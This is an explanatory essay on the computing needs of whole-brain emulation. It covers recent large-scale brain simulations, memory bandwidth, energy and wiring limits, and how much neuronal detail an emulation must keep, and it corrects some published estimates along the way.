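In November 2025 a team from Japan and the United States presented a simulation of a mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons in 86 regions. The team used its computing power to model each neuron in detail instead of simulating a larger number of neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *One of worlds most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the model calculates the flow of ions and the voltage in many separate compartments of each neuron. The institute, a research centre in Seattle, supplied the data on cell types and connections.

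The simulated neurons are detailed but incomplete. The project page for Neulite, the simulation software, describes them as perisomatic models. In the Allen Institute's database, that term means that a model neuron has spike-producing ion channels only near the cell body. Its dendrites conduct signals passively, whereas real dendrites also have active channels.

The simulation ran on Fugaku and took at most 32 seconds for each second of brain time. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. This one ran so fast because it had so much hardware for each neuron. It used 145,728 machines, according to the CerebroSim preprint by Feng and colleagues. With 48 processor cores per machine, each core simulated only one or two neurons, compared with about 7,700 in CerebroSim.

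We can use the run for a rough check on the older estimates of what emulation needs. Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Over 32 seconds, that is

7.31 × 10¹⁵ × 32 ÷ 9 million ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

for each neuron per simulated second. For 86 billion such neurons, a real-time simulation would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. This is about a fifth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for an emulation at the level of electrophysiology, and over a thousand times what El Capitan can do. It is probably too high for a human brain, because most of our neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that would need fewer compartments.

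Arkhipov believes that a model of a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. That would be more than 600 times as many neurons on the same machine. If the running time grew in proportion, each simulated second would take about six hours.

He says that running a brain model on a supercomputer doesn't make it "complete or accurate". This one has no plasticity, lacks the chemicals that regulate whole groups of neurons, and represents input from the senses only roughly. Researchers don't yet have the data to fill these gaps. In the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, calls the simulation "only the first step".

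### CerebroSim

CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues' simulation on the LineShine supercomputer, is the strongest evidence so far that the number of neurons and connections in a human brain does not put it beyond the reach of existing computers. The full model ran on as few as 4,608 of LineShine's 22,680 machines, about a fifth of them.

Like the Digital Brain, it uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and takes its layout from brain scans. Feng and colleagues had to find efficient ways to send spikes between machines, deliver them to neurons, and store the connections.

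The simulation divides the brain among nearly 300,000 processes, each a separate copy of the program with its own share of the neurons. A typical process has to send spikes to about 19,000 others, in messages that average only 357 bytes. LineShine's network works at full efficiency with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message directly would waste most of its capacity. CerebroSim therefore passes spikes along in several hops, and at each stop it combines all the spikes going the same way into one larger packet.

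The program also makes use of the time a spike takes to travel along an axon, which averages about 76 time steps in this model. Spikes that aren't due soon can wait, so the program sends the urgent ones first and the rest while the processors are busy with other work. In the team's tests, the whole simulation ran 59% to 262% faster with this method than with a standard one that sends every spike to every process.

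**Dividing the target neurons.** Several threads run at once inside each process, and they can interfere with one another. Suppose a neuron's running total is 5, and two arriving spikes should add 2 and 3. If two threads both read the 5 before either writes its answer, one writes 7 and the other writes 8, so the total ends up as 7 or 8 instead of 10. Programmers usually prevent this by making one thread wait for the other, which takes time.

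CerebroSim gives each thread its own set of receiving neurons. Every thread reads all the incoming spikes but updates only the neurons in its own set, so two threads can never write to the same neuron and neither has to wait. The drawback is that every thread repeats the same reading.

An ordinary index of connections has an entry for every neuron that might send a spike. With 86 billion neurons and 8 bytes per entry, each process would need 688 gigabytes for the index alone, more than the 576 gigabytes of memory in a whole LineShine machine. CerebroSim keeps entries only for neurons that have a target in that process. In a test on 144 machines with 0.78% of the brain's regions, this cut memory use to 65% of the original.

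Regenerating the synapses from a random seed, instead of storing them, brought it down to 21.8%. This technique rules out learning. If a neuron's seed produces a synapse of strength 0.5 and learning raises the strength to 0.6, the generator still returns 0.5 the next time the neuron fires.

Feng and colleagues don't say whether the full run used regeneration, but it may not have needed to. The 4,608 machines have about 2.7 petabytes of memory, or 27 bytes for each of the 100 trillion synapses, which is enough for a complete record of each one with some left over for the index. Their stated reason for leaving out plasticity is a lack of biological data to set it, not a lack of memory.

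They tested how well the program handles larger models by increasing the number of machines and the size of the model together. The computation took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds across runs on 144 to 18,432 machines. With communication time included, the main phase of the largest run was 91% as efficient as that of the smallest.

The preprint does not give the amount of brain activity these runs simulated, so their slowdown factor cannot be calculated. If they covered one second, the simulation was about 2,900 times slower than real time, and if they covered a minute, it was about 48 times slower. This difference is important for judging whether emulation is practical, so any claim that CerebroSim is a working human brain in software should include how fast it ran.

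The biological results are modest. Feng and colleagues plot the spikes of 5,638 simulated neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch. The firing is steady in a normal state and more irregular and clustered in a model of epilepsy. They acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and real brain scans. They hope better models of blood flow will help resolve it.

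### Plans for JUPITER

Markus Diesmann, who worked on the 2013 K computer run, now leads a project at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany to simulate a network the size of the human cortex on JUPITER, Europe's fastest supercomputer. Tangermann writes in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer* that the team has shown a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections could run on JUPITER.

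The evidence in the preprint by Golosio and colleagues, who include Diesmann, is more limited. Their largest actual simulation had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses, and ran on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The computing centre's rules didn't allow larger runs. To estimate how much memory a bigger network would take, they had four GPUs build their share of it as if the rest existed, without simulating any activity. They conclude from this that JUPITER could hold a network about the size of the human cortex, with a record for every synapse.

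That projection is reasonable, since memory use is fairly easy to predict. But we can't infer from it how fast the full network would run, and nobody seems to have reported a completed run of that size on JUPITER.

### Neuromorphic machines

The largest neuromorphic machines hold much smaller networks than these simulations. SpiNNaker, with a million processor cores, was designed to simulate about a billion simple neurons in real time. Intel's Hala Point, announced in 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on 1,152 chips. In 2025 Zhejiang University in China announced Darwin Monkey, with more than 2 billion neurons and over 100 billion synapses on 960 chips. A successor to SpiNNaker in Dresden is planned to hold at least 5 billion neurons.

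These figures are the most each machine can hold, and no one has necessarily run a brain model that large on any of them. The neuron counts also make the machines seem closer to a human brain than they are, because Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, whereas a neuron in the human cortex has thousands. It would take nearly 800 Hala Points to hold 100 trillion synapses.

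Such machines do better on speed, as they can run their networks in real time or faster. Wang and Aimone think brain simulation may have to move towards neuromorphic hardware as models become more complex and varied, because GPUs work best when every neuron follows the same equations. Lu and colleagues are more doubtful. They say present neuromorphic systems have too little hardware for a human brain and have difficulty with its irregular long-distance connections.

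### What the brain-sized models leave out

The scans behind the human-scale models are far too coarse to show individual connections. In CerebroSim, an average voxel of the cortex contains about 870,000 neurons. A scan can suggest how strongly two voxels are linked, but not which neurons in one connect to which neurons in the other. A synapse carries signals only one way, but a scan can't show the direction of a link, as Lu and colleagues note.

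The scans determine little of the Digital Brain's wiring. Only 0.72% of its pairs of voxels are linked, so about 4 million numbers describe the long-distance wiring of a network with tens of trillions of synapses. The finer detail comes from general rules and random draws. With a different random seed, the program would produce another network that fits the scan just as well but has different connections between its neurons. If a person's memories depend on which neurons connect and how strongly, neither network would contain them.

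No human-scale simulation has reproduced a human memory or carried out a human task from start to finish. The closest are the simulations of the cerebellum's eye reflex and the Digital Brain's picture ratings. For the Digital Brain, the researchers had to supply the visual response from the person's own scan. The networks also can't learn, because their synapses are fixed.

Thomas Nowotny, a co-author of the work on rewiring in GeNN, told New Scientist that even if researchers can make simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain". His objection is consistent with CerebroSim's results. Even if a computer has room for 100 trillion synapses, someone still has to measure what values to give them, and a faster computer would not provide those measurements.

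## Do data movement, wiring and energy set a limit?

Data movement, wiring and energy make a human-scale emulation slow and expensive to run, but they don't rule out one made of simple spiking neurons. On paper, existing clusters have enough memory bandwidth, even allowing for a lot of waste. They would use hundreds of thousands of times as much power as a brain, though, and memory and network links are improving more slowly than processors.

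### Why moving data is harder than arithmetic

In a brain, each synapse stores its strength where the signal arrives. In an ordinary computer, the processor has to fetch the strengths from memory, often thousands of them for a single spike. It then has to update the receiving neurons' running totals, which are scattered through memory.

Scattered access is slow partly because memory chips deliver data in blocks, often of 64 bytes. A program that needs four or eight of those bytes wastes most of the transfer. The processor must also wait for each block. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats a 1995 argument by the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee. Suppose a processor finds 80% of its data in fast on-chip memory and fetches the other 20% from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five cycles, the program spends longer on fetching than on arithmetic,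 and faster arithmetic won't speed it up.

Engineers describe the balance by arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP a program performs for each byte it moves. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and read 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, a program has to perform about

10¹⁵ ÷ (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 300 FLOP per byte.

Programs that multiply large matrices can reach this level because they use each number many times after fetching it. Delivering a spike takes only about one FLOP for every eight bytes of data moved. Even with its memory running at full speed, an H100 that only delivered spikes would perform about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or 0.04% of its peak.

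Moving data also takes far more energy than arithmetic. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for fetching 64 bits from main memory, compared with a few picojoules for an operation on the chip. These figures are for an older generation of chips, but the gap has not narrowed as fast as processors have improved.

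More elaborate model neurons face the same problem. In a 2020 analysis cited by Zanichelli and colleagues, Cremonesi's team found that memory bandwidth and delays between machines were key bottlenecks for every type of neuron model it examined.

Mishra bases the hardware objection on these facts in a March 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. He calculates barriers for wiring, memory bandwidth and energy, and concludes that emulating a brain on conventional chips is "infeasible at any realistic engineering timescale".

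### Flat chips and three-dimensional wiring

The first barrier comes from geometry. Engineers lay out a processor on a flat surface, while the brain's wiring runs in three dimensions. If you cut a brain in half, the cut is a surface that many wires can cross. If you cut a flat chip in half, the cut is a line with room for fewer. For a network of *N* neurons, the number of wires that can cross grows as *N*^(2/3) in three dimensions but only as *N*^(1/2) in two. The three-dimensional network's advantage therefore grows as

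*N*^(2/3) ÷ *N*^(1/2) = *N*^(1/6).

Mishra multiplies the sixth root of 86 billion by 7,000 targets per neuron and gets 4.6 million extra data movements per neuron in each time step. He gives the sixth root as about 660, but it is about 66, so the product should be about 460,000.

Correcting that slip doesn't remove the barrier, because he also assumes only 10 billion spikes per second here, compared with 86 billion in his bandwidth calculation. With 86 billion spikes and the correct root, the total is 4 × 10¹⁶ extra movements per second, close to his published 4.6 × 10¹⁶.

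The more serious problem is that the formula can't give an actual number of data movements, because it describes how a ratio grows and leaves out constant factors. Mishra is also inconsistent about what the result refers to, presenting it first as extra work for the whole network in one time step and then as extra work for each neuron. On the first reading, 460,000 extra movements per step would be trivial for a supercomputer.

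A 66-fold disadvantage is also small next to the difference in speed. An axon carries about one spike per second on average, while a wire on a chip can carry around a billion signals per second, so a chip with far fewer wires across its middle can still carry more traffic than the brain.

The bound applies to a single flat chip that holds the whole brain, which nobody needs to build. A supercomputer has thousands of chips connected by cables in three dimensions. In CerebroSim's largest run, each processor handled about 2.3 million neurons, and the sixth root of 2.3 million is only about 11.5. According to Feng and colleagues, the machines in LineShine are linked in a fat tree, a branching network with more capacity towards the top. In a full fat tree, the capacity between the two halves of the network grows in proportion to the number of machines, faster than the *N*^(2/3) of the brain's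 wiring.

We can check whether such a network could carry a brain's spikes. Each LineShine machine has network links with a combined speed of 200 gigabytes per second. Suppose that every neuron fires once a second and that all 100 trillion resulting deliveries travel between machines as separate 8-byte messages. Each of the 18,432 machines would then send

100 trillion × 8 bytes ÷ 18,432 ≈ 43 gigabytes per second.

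The actual amount of data would be smaller, since many synapses link neurons on the same machine and one message can go to several targets. But tiny messages use a network inefficiently, so CerebroSim combines them. Delay is less of a worry, because a message takes 1.07 microseconds to cross one link and could cross more than 900 links in a millisecond of brain time.

The network limits how much adding machines can speed up an emulation. Feng and colleagues ran a half-size brain model on 9,216 machines and then on 18,432. Doubling the machines made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because each machine finished its calculations before the communication was done and had to wait. The full-size model still scaled well at 18,432 machines, but it would presumably reach the same limit on a larger computer. This could prevent an emulation from running in real time even if there were money for more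 hardware.

### Does an emulation need too much memory bandwidth?

The second barrier is closer to the real difficulty. Mishra estimates the minimum bandwidth as

*B* = *N* × *f* × *F* × *b*,

where *N* is the number of neurons, *f* the average firing rate, *F* the number of targets per neuron and *b* the number of bytes the program moves for each target. He allows four bytes to read the synapse's strength and four to write the target's new state. With one spike per second,

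86 billion × 1 × 7,000 × 8 ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁵ bytes per second,

or 4.8 petabytes per second.

This is about 1,400 times the bandwidth of one H100. At 0.1 spikes per second the shortfall is about 140-fold, and Mishra estimates that memory would take 20 to 30 years to improve that much. But he is comparing a whole brain with one GPU. About 1,400 H100s together would have enough bandwidth, and a builder can buy that many without waiting for a better GPU.

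He also makes the stronger point that scattered access typically achieves only 1% to 10% of a GPU's peak bandwidth. Allowing for this raises the requirement to between 14,000 and 140,000 GPUs. xAI's Colossus cluster started with 100,000 H100s and had about 200,000 GPUs by 2025, which is more than even the highest estimate requires.

The calculation also overestimates the number of synapses. It applies a cortical average to every neuron, which gives 600 trillion, six times the total Mishra states elsewhere in the preprint. With 100 trillion, the required bandwidth falls to 0.8 petabytes per second. About 240 H100s could supply that at full efficiency, or 2,400 to 24,000 at the lower efficiencies he uses.

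Storing 100 trillion synapses at 8 bytes each takes about 10,000 H100s. Each H100 can read its entire 80 gigabytes about 42 times a second, but at one spike per neuron per second, the program needs each synapse only once a second. Reading the synapses therefore uses about 2.4% of the available bandwidth. That share doesn't depend on the number of synapses, because a larger network needs proportionally more GPUs to store it, and each GPU adds bandwidth as well as memory.

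Reading and updating the receiving neurons' totals roughly doubles the traffic, so the program would need to achieve about 5% of peak bandwidth. Saving changed connection strengths would raise that further. These figures are within the 1% to 10% range, which makes real-time emulation on 10,000 GPUs borderline. At 1% efficiency, it would take about 48,000 GPUs.

Good data layout can help. CerebroSim stores each sending neuron's synapses together, so a processor can fetch the next record while it works on the current one. The scattered memory accesses are then mostly updates to the receiving neurons. If each of 10,000 GPUs handled 8.6 million neurons, their running totals would take only about 34 megabytes at 4 bytes each, and much of that could stay in fast on-chip memory. The benefit of storing synapses together shrinks as the number of machines grows, because each machine holds fewer of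 any one neuron's synapses.

A poor choice of algorithm can make emulation infeasible. If a program updated all 100 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond, whether or not spikes had arrived, it would move 8 × 10¹⁸ bytes per second. That would take about 2.4 million H100s even at full efficiency.

Mishra concedes that his three barriers are "lower bounds, not impossibility proofs". He estimates that a cluster of 10,000 to a million GPUs could overcome all three. He considers that impractical, but companies had already built clusters in the lower part of this range when he posted the preprint.

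### One per cent of peak

CerebroSim shows how far actual performance can fall below a computer's advertised speed. Feng and colleagues report that their largest run sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 18,432 machines, each with a peak of about 120.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The combined peak was

18,432 × 120.6 × 10¹² ≈ 2.22 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s,

so the simulation used

24.44 × 10¹⁵ ÷ (2.22 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 1.1% of it.

The network between the machines was not the main cause, because most of the shortfall was already present at small scale. The smallest run in the same series, on only 144 machines, reached 0.21 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about 1.2% of their peak. This fits the preprint's description of spike delivery as "primarily memory-bound", with irregular reads and little arithmetic per read.

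Delivering spikes takes little arithmetic, so a simulation can use a small share of a computer's peak FLOP/s without being slow. Peak FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how fast an emulation would run.

LineShine does better on bandwidth. Each of its processors can read about 4 terabytes per second from its fastest memory, so the 36,864 processors in the largest run had a combined bandwidth of about 147 petabytes per second. That is about thirty times the 4.8 petabytes in Mishra's calculation. The run's slowdown factor is unknown, so the run doesn't show whether a program could use enough of this bandwidth to reach real time.

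### Dense arithmetic and sparse networks

Jacob Cannell raises a related objection to Byrnes's claim that one gaming PC could probably run human-level AI. He accepts Byrnes's estimate that about 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses per second, but denies that a graphics card rated at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s could handle them. The card reaches that speed only when it multiplies dense matrices, in which most entries are nonzero, but the brain's connections are sparse, and even most nearby neurons are not connected to each other.

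A program could fill in the missing connections with zeros. Cannell estimates that the cortex has at most a tenth of the possible local connections, so including the zeros for a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 10¹⁵ entries. Using each one 100 times a second would take 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure. If the program skipped the zeros instead, the speed of reading memory would limit it. At one byte per operation, it would have to read 10¹⁴ bytes per second, and an RTX 4090 can read about 10¹². Cannell concludes that the model would need about 100 of these cards.

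Byrnes thinks the card has plenty of bandwidth because he expects an AI's knowledge to be compact. The card could read 10 gigabytes, his original estimate of what a brain stores, 100 times a second, or 100 gigabytes, his later limit, 10 times a second if it had room for that much. He also points out that people often fail to make a connection until something reminds them, which suggests that most stored information is inactive at any moment. A program might then need to read only a small part of its stored information for each thought.

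Cannell repeats his objection that compact storage takes more computation to use. For instance, a search tree can take up more space than a compressed version of the same data, but a computer can find an answer by reading only a small part of the tree. He thinks the brain makes a similar trade-off by having many synapses but few active at a time.

An emulation has to keep the brain's sparse network in any case, but Cannell's numbers don't make emulation infeasible. About 100 H100s could perform 10¹⁷ dense FLOP/s. Storing the synapses would again take more hardware than reaching that speed. His 100 gaming cards would have 2.4 terabytes of memory in total, while 100 trillion synapses take 100 terabytes at one byte each, which would need about 4,200 cards.

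Large language models show that AI can do a lot with dense networks, unlike the brain's sparse one, but they also have to move a lot of data. When a model writes text for one user, it has to read its stored weights again for each new word or word fragment. Gholami and colleagues compared GPT-2, which generates text this way, with BERT-Base, a model of similar size that processes a whole passage at once. The two needed similar amounts of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer to run. Companies reduce this problem by processing many users' requests together, so that the model reads its weights once for all of them. Emulations of different people couldn't share synapse data in this way, because their synapses would be different.

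### Memory is improving more slowly than processors

Over about twenty years, Gholami and colleagues found, the peak speed of server processors grew 3.0 times every two years. Memory bandwidth grew 1.6 times and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4 times. The differences add up:

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years | Time to improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak processor speed | 3.0 times | 60,000 times | about 4 years |
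| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 times | 100 times | about 10 years |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4 times | 30 times | about 14 years |

Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator as it stood in 2004. El Capitan performs about 42,400 times as many operations per second but has only 540 times as much memory.

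Data movement is the strongest part of the hardware objection. If it limits an emulation, a forecast based on the growth of FLOP/s will give too early a date. A builder can make up for slow memory by buying more machines, but this adds to the cost, and eventually the links between the machines become the bottleneck.

The gap results partly from design choices. Gholami and colleagues point out that designers of AI chips have prioritized peak arithmetic speed, often by leaving out the layers of fast memory that help ordinary processors handle irregular data. They suggest giving up some of that speed to make better use of memory. Patel and Singh think the most promising near-term response to the problem in language models is processing-in-memory, which puts arithmetic circuits in or near the memory chips. This design also resembles the brain, where storage and computation happen in the same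 place.

Mishra proposes a more radical machine that would stack at least ten layers of neuromorphic circuits and use light to carry signals over longer distances. Because one light channel can carry many wavelengths at once, it could send a spike to many destinations without a separate wire for each. The first version would have a billion neurons and use no more than 500 watts. Nobody has built one, and he lists removing heat from so many layers among the unsolved problems. Writing in a different context, Patel and Singh judge that neuromorphic and photonic (light-based) computing are not yet ready for the largest AI workloads.

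### Twenty watts and several megawatts

The third barrier is energy. Mishra multiplies 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second by 60 picojoules per operation and gets 6 kilowatts. He then adds the energy for memory access, which brings the total to between 60 kilowatts and 6 megawatts. His summary compares the highest figure, 6 megawatts, with the brain's 20 watts.

His figure of 60 picojoules is far too high for the arithmetic alone. He divides the H100's 700 watts by 10¹³ operations per second, which gives 70 picojoules, not 60. Nvidia rates the chip at about 10¹⁵ operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic, a hundred times more than he assumes, so each operation uses about 0.7 picojoules.

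This correction matters less than it seems to, because an emulation uses most of its energy to move data. Mishra gives 640 picojoules for reading 64 bits from main memory. At one such read per synaptic operation, 10¹⁴ operations per second would take 64 kilowatts, or 130 to 260 kilowatts with the higher figures from Patel and Singh.

A real cluster would use more than that, because it has to power all the chips that store the synapse data. At their full 700 watts each, 10,000 H100s use 7 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. They would use somewhat less while waiting for data. So Mishra's 6 megawatts is a reasonable estimate for a GPU cluster, even though the calculation behind it is faulty.

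| | Power |
|---|---|
| Human brain | 20 watts |
| Proposed light-based machine, one billion neurons | up to 500 watts |
| Memory reads for 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second | 64 to 260 kilowatts |
| 10,000 H100s, enough to store 100 trillion synapses | 7 megawatts |
| 100,000 H100s, the original Colossus | 70 megawatts |
| All data centres in 2025, on average | about 55 gigawatts |

The last figure comes from an International Energy Agency estimate, cited by Patel and Singh, that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025.

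A 7-megawatt emulation would use 350,000 times as much power as the brain it copied. If energy efficiency improved by 15% a year, the upper end of Mishra's range for recent progress, matching the brain would take about 90 years. The emulation would be extremely inefficient, but it would be infeasible only if nobody could supply the power. The GPUs in the original Colossus alone already needed ten times as much.

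At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $700 an hour. Byrnes's argument that energy hardly matters for AI therefore doesn't carry over to emulation on GPUs. He reasons that even a chip that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would cost only about $2 an hour to run, but the GPUs would use hundreds of times as much power as that chip. If the emulation ran 50 times slower than real time, each hour of simulated life would cost about $35,000 in electricity.

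Energy therefore matters more for how many emulations people could run than for whether they could run one. All the electricity that the world's data centres used in 2025 could have powered about 8,000 emulations of this kind.

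## How much biological detail must an emulation keep?

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation must keep, and the answer could greatly change the computing power needed for the same number of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates range from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons to 10²⁵ FLOP/s if the brain's chemistry is included, a ten-million-fold difference. Current evidence suggests that a model can reproduce a neuron's spikes without most of the cell's machinery. There is much less evidence about what a model needs in order to learn as the neuron does, or to respond to chemicals that drift through the tissue.

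### From point neurons to molecules

In a point neuron, each arriving spike changes a single voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength but not its position.

In a real neuron the voltage varies along the dendrites, so the effect of a synapse depends on its position. Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, re-creates a known example with nine synapses along one branch of a mouse neuron. The voltage at the cell body depends on whether the spikes arrive in order from the tip of the branch inwards or in the reverse order. A point neuron with nine equal synapses would respond identically to both orders.

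To capture this effect, a program has to divide the dendrites into compartments, and the amount of computation grows with the number of compartments. A detailed model of a rat neuron used in *Active dendrites enable robust spiking computations despite timing jitter* has 439 segments. Modellers can also use fewer compartments. *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics* describes a model neuron with only two compartments and another version that reduces a rat neuron's dendrites to 14.

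The next level adds ion channels, proteins that let charged particles through the cell's membrane. Many open only at certain voltages, so each type adds equations to each compartment. An especially important type, the NMDA receptor, opens fully only if a chemical signal arrives while the membrane around it is already partly active, so neighbouring synapses can boost one another. If enough of these receptors open together, they produce an NMDA spike, a long local pulse in the dendrite. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a model of one type of human cortical neuron can produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in the equivalent rat neuron.

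Even a simplified neuron takes more computation to simulate when it includes NMDA receptors. Skaar, Haug and Plesser (2025) note in *A simplified model of NMDA-receptor-mediated dynamics in leaky integrate-and-fire neurons* that, in a widely used model, calculating the NMDA current separately for each synapse is "prohibitively slow for all but small networks".

Chemical reactions are the next level of detail below the channels. Calcium that enters near a synapse can trigger reactions that strengthen or weaken the synapse, and other signals change which proteins the cell makes. A program can track the concentration of each chemical or, with far more computation, every molecule.

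Some signals bypass synapses. Neurons release chemicals such as dopamine and neuropeptides (short protein-like molecules) that spread through the tissue and change the behavior of many cells. Glia also take up and release chemicals. A program could store one concentration for each chemical in a small region and apply it to thousands of neurons, so these signals may add little computation. It is harder to find out which neurons respond to which chemicals, and how.

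### Imitating a neuron with an artificial network

In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published a study of how large an artificial neural network must be to imitate one cortical neuron. The neuron they imitated was a detailed computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron with long, branching dendrites, from the part of a rat's cortex that handles touch.

The team fed the model random spikes for more than 200 hours of simulated time and recorded its output. They then trained artificial networks to predict that output, one millisecond at a time, from the preceding spikes. The first network to succeed had seven layers with 128 channels each and used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. It accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell body's voltage.

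The team scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The seven-layer network reached 0.9911. Across 75 networks of different sizes, only those with five to eight layers passed the team's threshold of 0.9910.

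The researchers then removed the NMDA receptors from the model neuron and increased its input so that it kept firing at the same average rate. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units could then reproduce the neuron's output from only 43 milliseconds of input. So most of the need for a deeper network came from NMDA receptors interacting with the branching dendrites. For a simple integrate-and-fire neuron, a network with a single hidden unit was enough.

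This method needed five to eight layers to imitate the neuron, but a better method might need a much smaller network. Beniaguev calls the network's size an "upper bound" on the neuron's complexity, because training may have missed a smaller solution and the team tried only two kinds of network. The kind that succeeded had no memory, so it had to reprocess the last 153 milliseconds of input for every prediction, whereas a neuron retains the effects of past input in its voltages and chemistry.

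*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes an artificial neuron with memory values that fade at different rates. It passed the same accuracy threshold with 53,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while the original network needed about 10 million. Another version, Branch-ELM, which first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses much as a dendrite branch might, needed only 8,000.

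We can work out roughly what each network would cost for a whole brain. If a program uses every parameter for one multiplication and one addition per simulated millisecond, 86 billion neurons take

parameters × 2 × 1,000 × 86 billion FLOP/s.

| Network that imitates the neuron | Parameters | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 2021 | 10 million | 1.7 × 10²¹ |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |
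| Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron | 53,000 | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,000 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The estimate falls more than a thousandfold, although the number of neurons and the neuron being imitated stay the same. The lowest figure is just within El Capitan's peak speed but still about 500 to 5,000 times the figure for point neurons.

These totals treat every neuron as a large pyramidal cell, which makes them too high, because most of the brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells with few inputs. Other simplifications could make them too low. The imitated neuron had only 1,278 input channels, fewer than the number of synapses on many cortical neurons, and its synapses didn't change with learning.

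Human neurons may also be harder to imitate than rat neurons. The networks that accompany a 2026 study by Ido Aizenbud, Daniela Yoeli and colleagues, described on the page *FCI neuron TCNs*, apply the same three-layer design to 24 neuron models. The researchers turn its accuracy on each one into an index of complexity:

index = log₁₀(1000 × (1 − AUC)) ÷ 2.

A neuron scores 0 if the network predicts it with an AUC of 0.999, and 1 if the AUC is 0.9. *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex* reports that human neurons score significantly higher than rat ones, mainly because of their larger dendrites, different branching and NMDA receptors.

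Researchers are still finding ways to simulate neurons with less computation. In *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026), a single compartment closely matches the cell-body voltage of a detailed model of a neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory. A small learned network supplies the current that would have flowed to and from the dendrites. The combination runs up to 10 times faster than the detailed model. Adjusting the compartment's own constants without the network gave a worse match, so the dendrites' effect mattered, but reproducing it didn't require simulating every branch.

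A network of complex neurons can perform better than a larger network of simpler ones with the same number of parameters. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (Spieler, Martius and Levina, 2026) compared ways of dividing a fixed number of parameters between adding neurons and making each neuron more complex. On tasks with spoken digits and text, networks of moderately complex neurons did best. When the researchers quadrupled the number of parameters for the text task, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. These were artificial networks doing artificial tasks, but the results suggest a reason why evolution might have favoured complex neurons.

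### The sceptics' case

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued that the usual estimates of the brain's computing power were far too low because they ignored computation inside neurons. Dendrites produce their own spikes, and he compared a single neuron to a convolutional network, then the leading type of artificial network for image recognition. He therefore estimated that the brain performs 10²¹ operations per second, which he called a lower bound because it left out proteins, genes and glia. He thought computers were unlikely to match it before about 2080.

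Dettmers was right that dendrites compute, as later work on NMDA receptors illustrates. But his figure of 10²¹ depends on his choice of method. He acknowledged that standard differential equations can reproduce neurons' activity well enough with much less computation, but he chose convolution because programmers can train a convolutional model to store useful information. The table above shows how much computation a different method can save. He gave no figure for the proteins and genes, so we can't use that part of his argument to estimate how much more computing power an emulation would need.

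The cell's inner machinery is hardest to leave out when emulating learning. Beniaguev describes a 2002 experiment on neurons from the hippocampus, in which synapses far out on the dendrites grew stronger even when the cell's own spikes could not travel back to them. Blocking either NMDA receptors or another type of calcium channel cut the strengthening by about half, and blocking both almost abolished it. A learning rule based only on when the two connected neurons fire would miss this change.

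The small networks that imitate neurons predict spikes and the voltage at the cell body, but not the calcium at each synapse. The networks would need additional outputs before an emulation could use them with a calcium-based learning rule. Those outputs would require more computation, and the 8,000-parameter figure doesn't include them.

The philosopher Paul Thagard raised a different objection in 2022. He argued that all real information processing takes energy, and that the amount depends on the material. He concluded that minds can't be independent of what they are made of, as advocates of uploading tend to assume. But two machines can run the same program on very different amounts of electricity, and a GPU cluster that used hundreds of thousands of times as much power as a brain could still calculate the same spikes. Energy use affects what people can build and afford, so Thagard's argument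 is a good reason to doubt that emulations would be cheap or common, but it doesn't show that they wouldn't work.

Chirimuuta argues that energy limits led the brain to use its chemistry for signalling. If she is right, nobody can separate the brain's program from its material the way engineers separate software from a chip.

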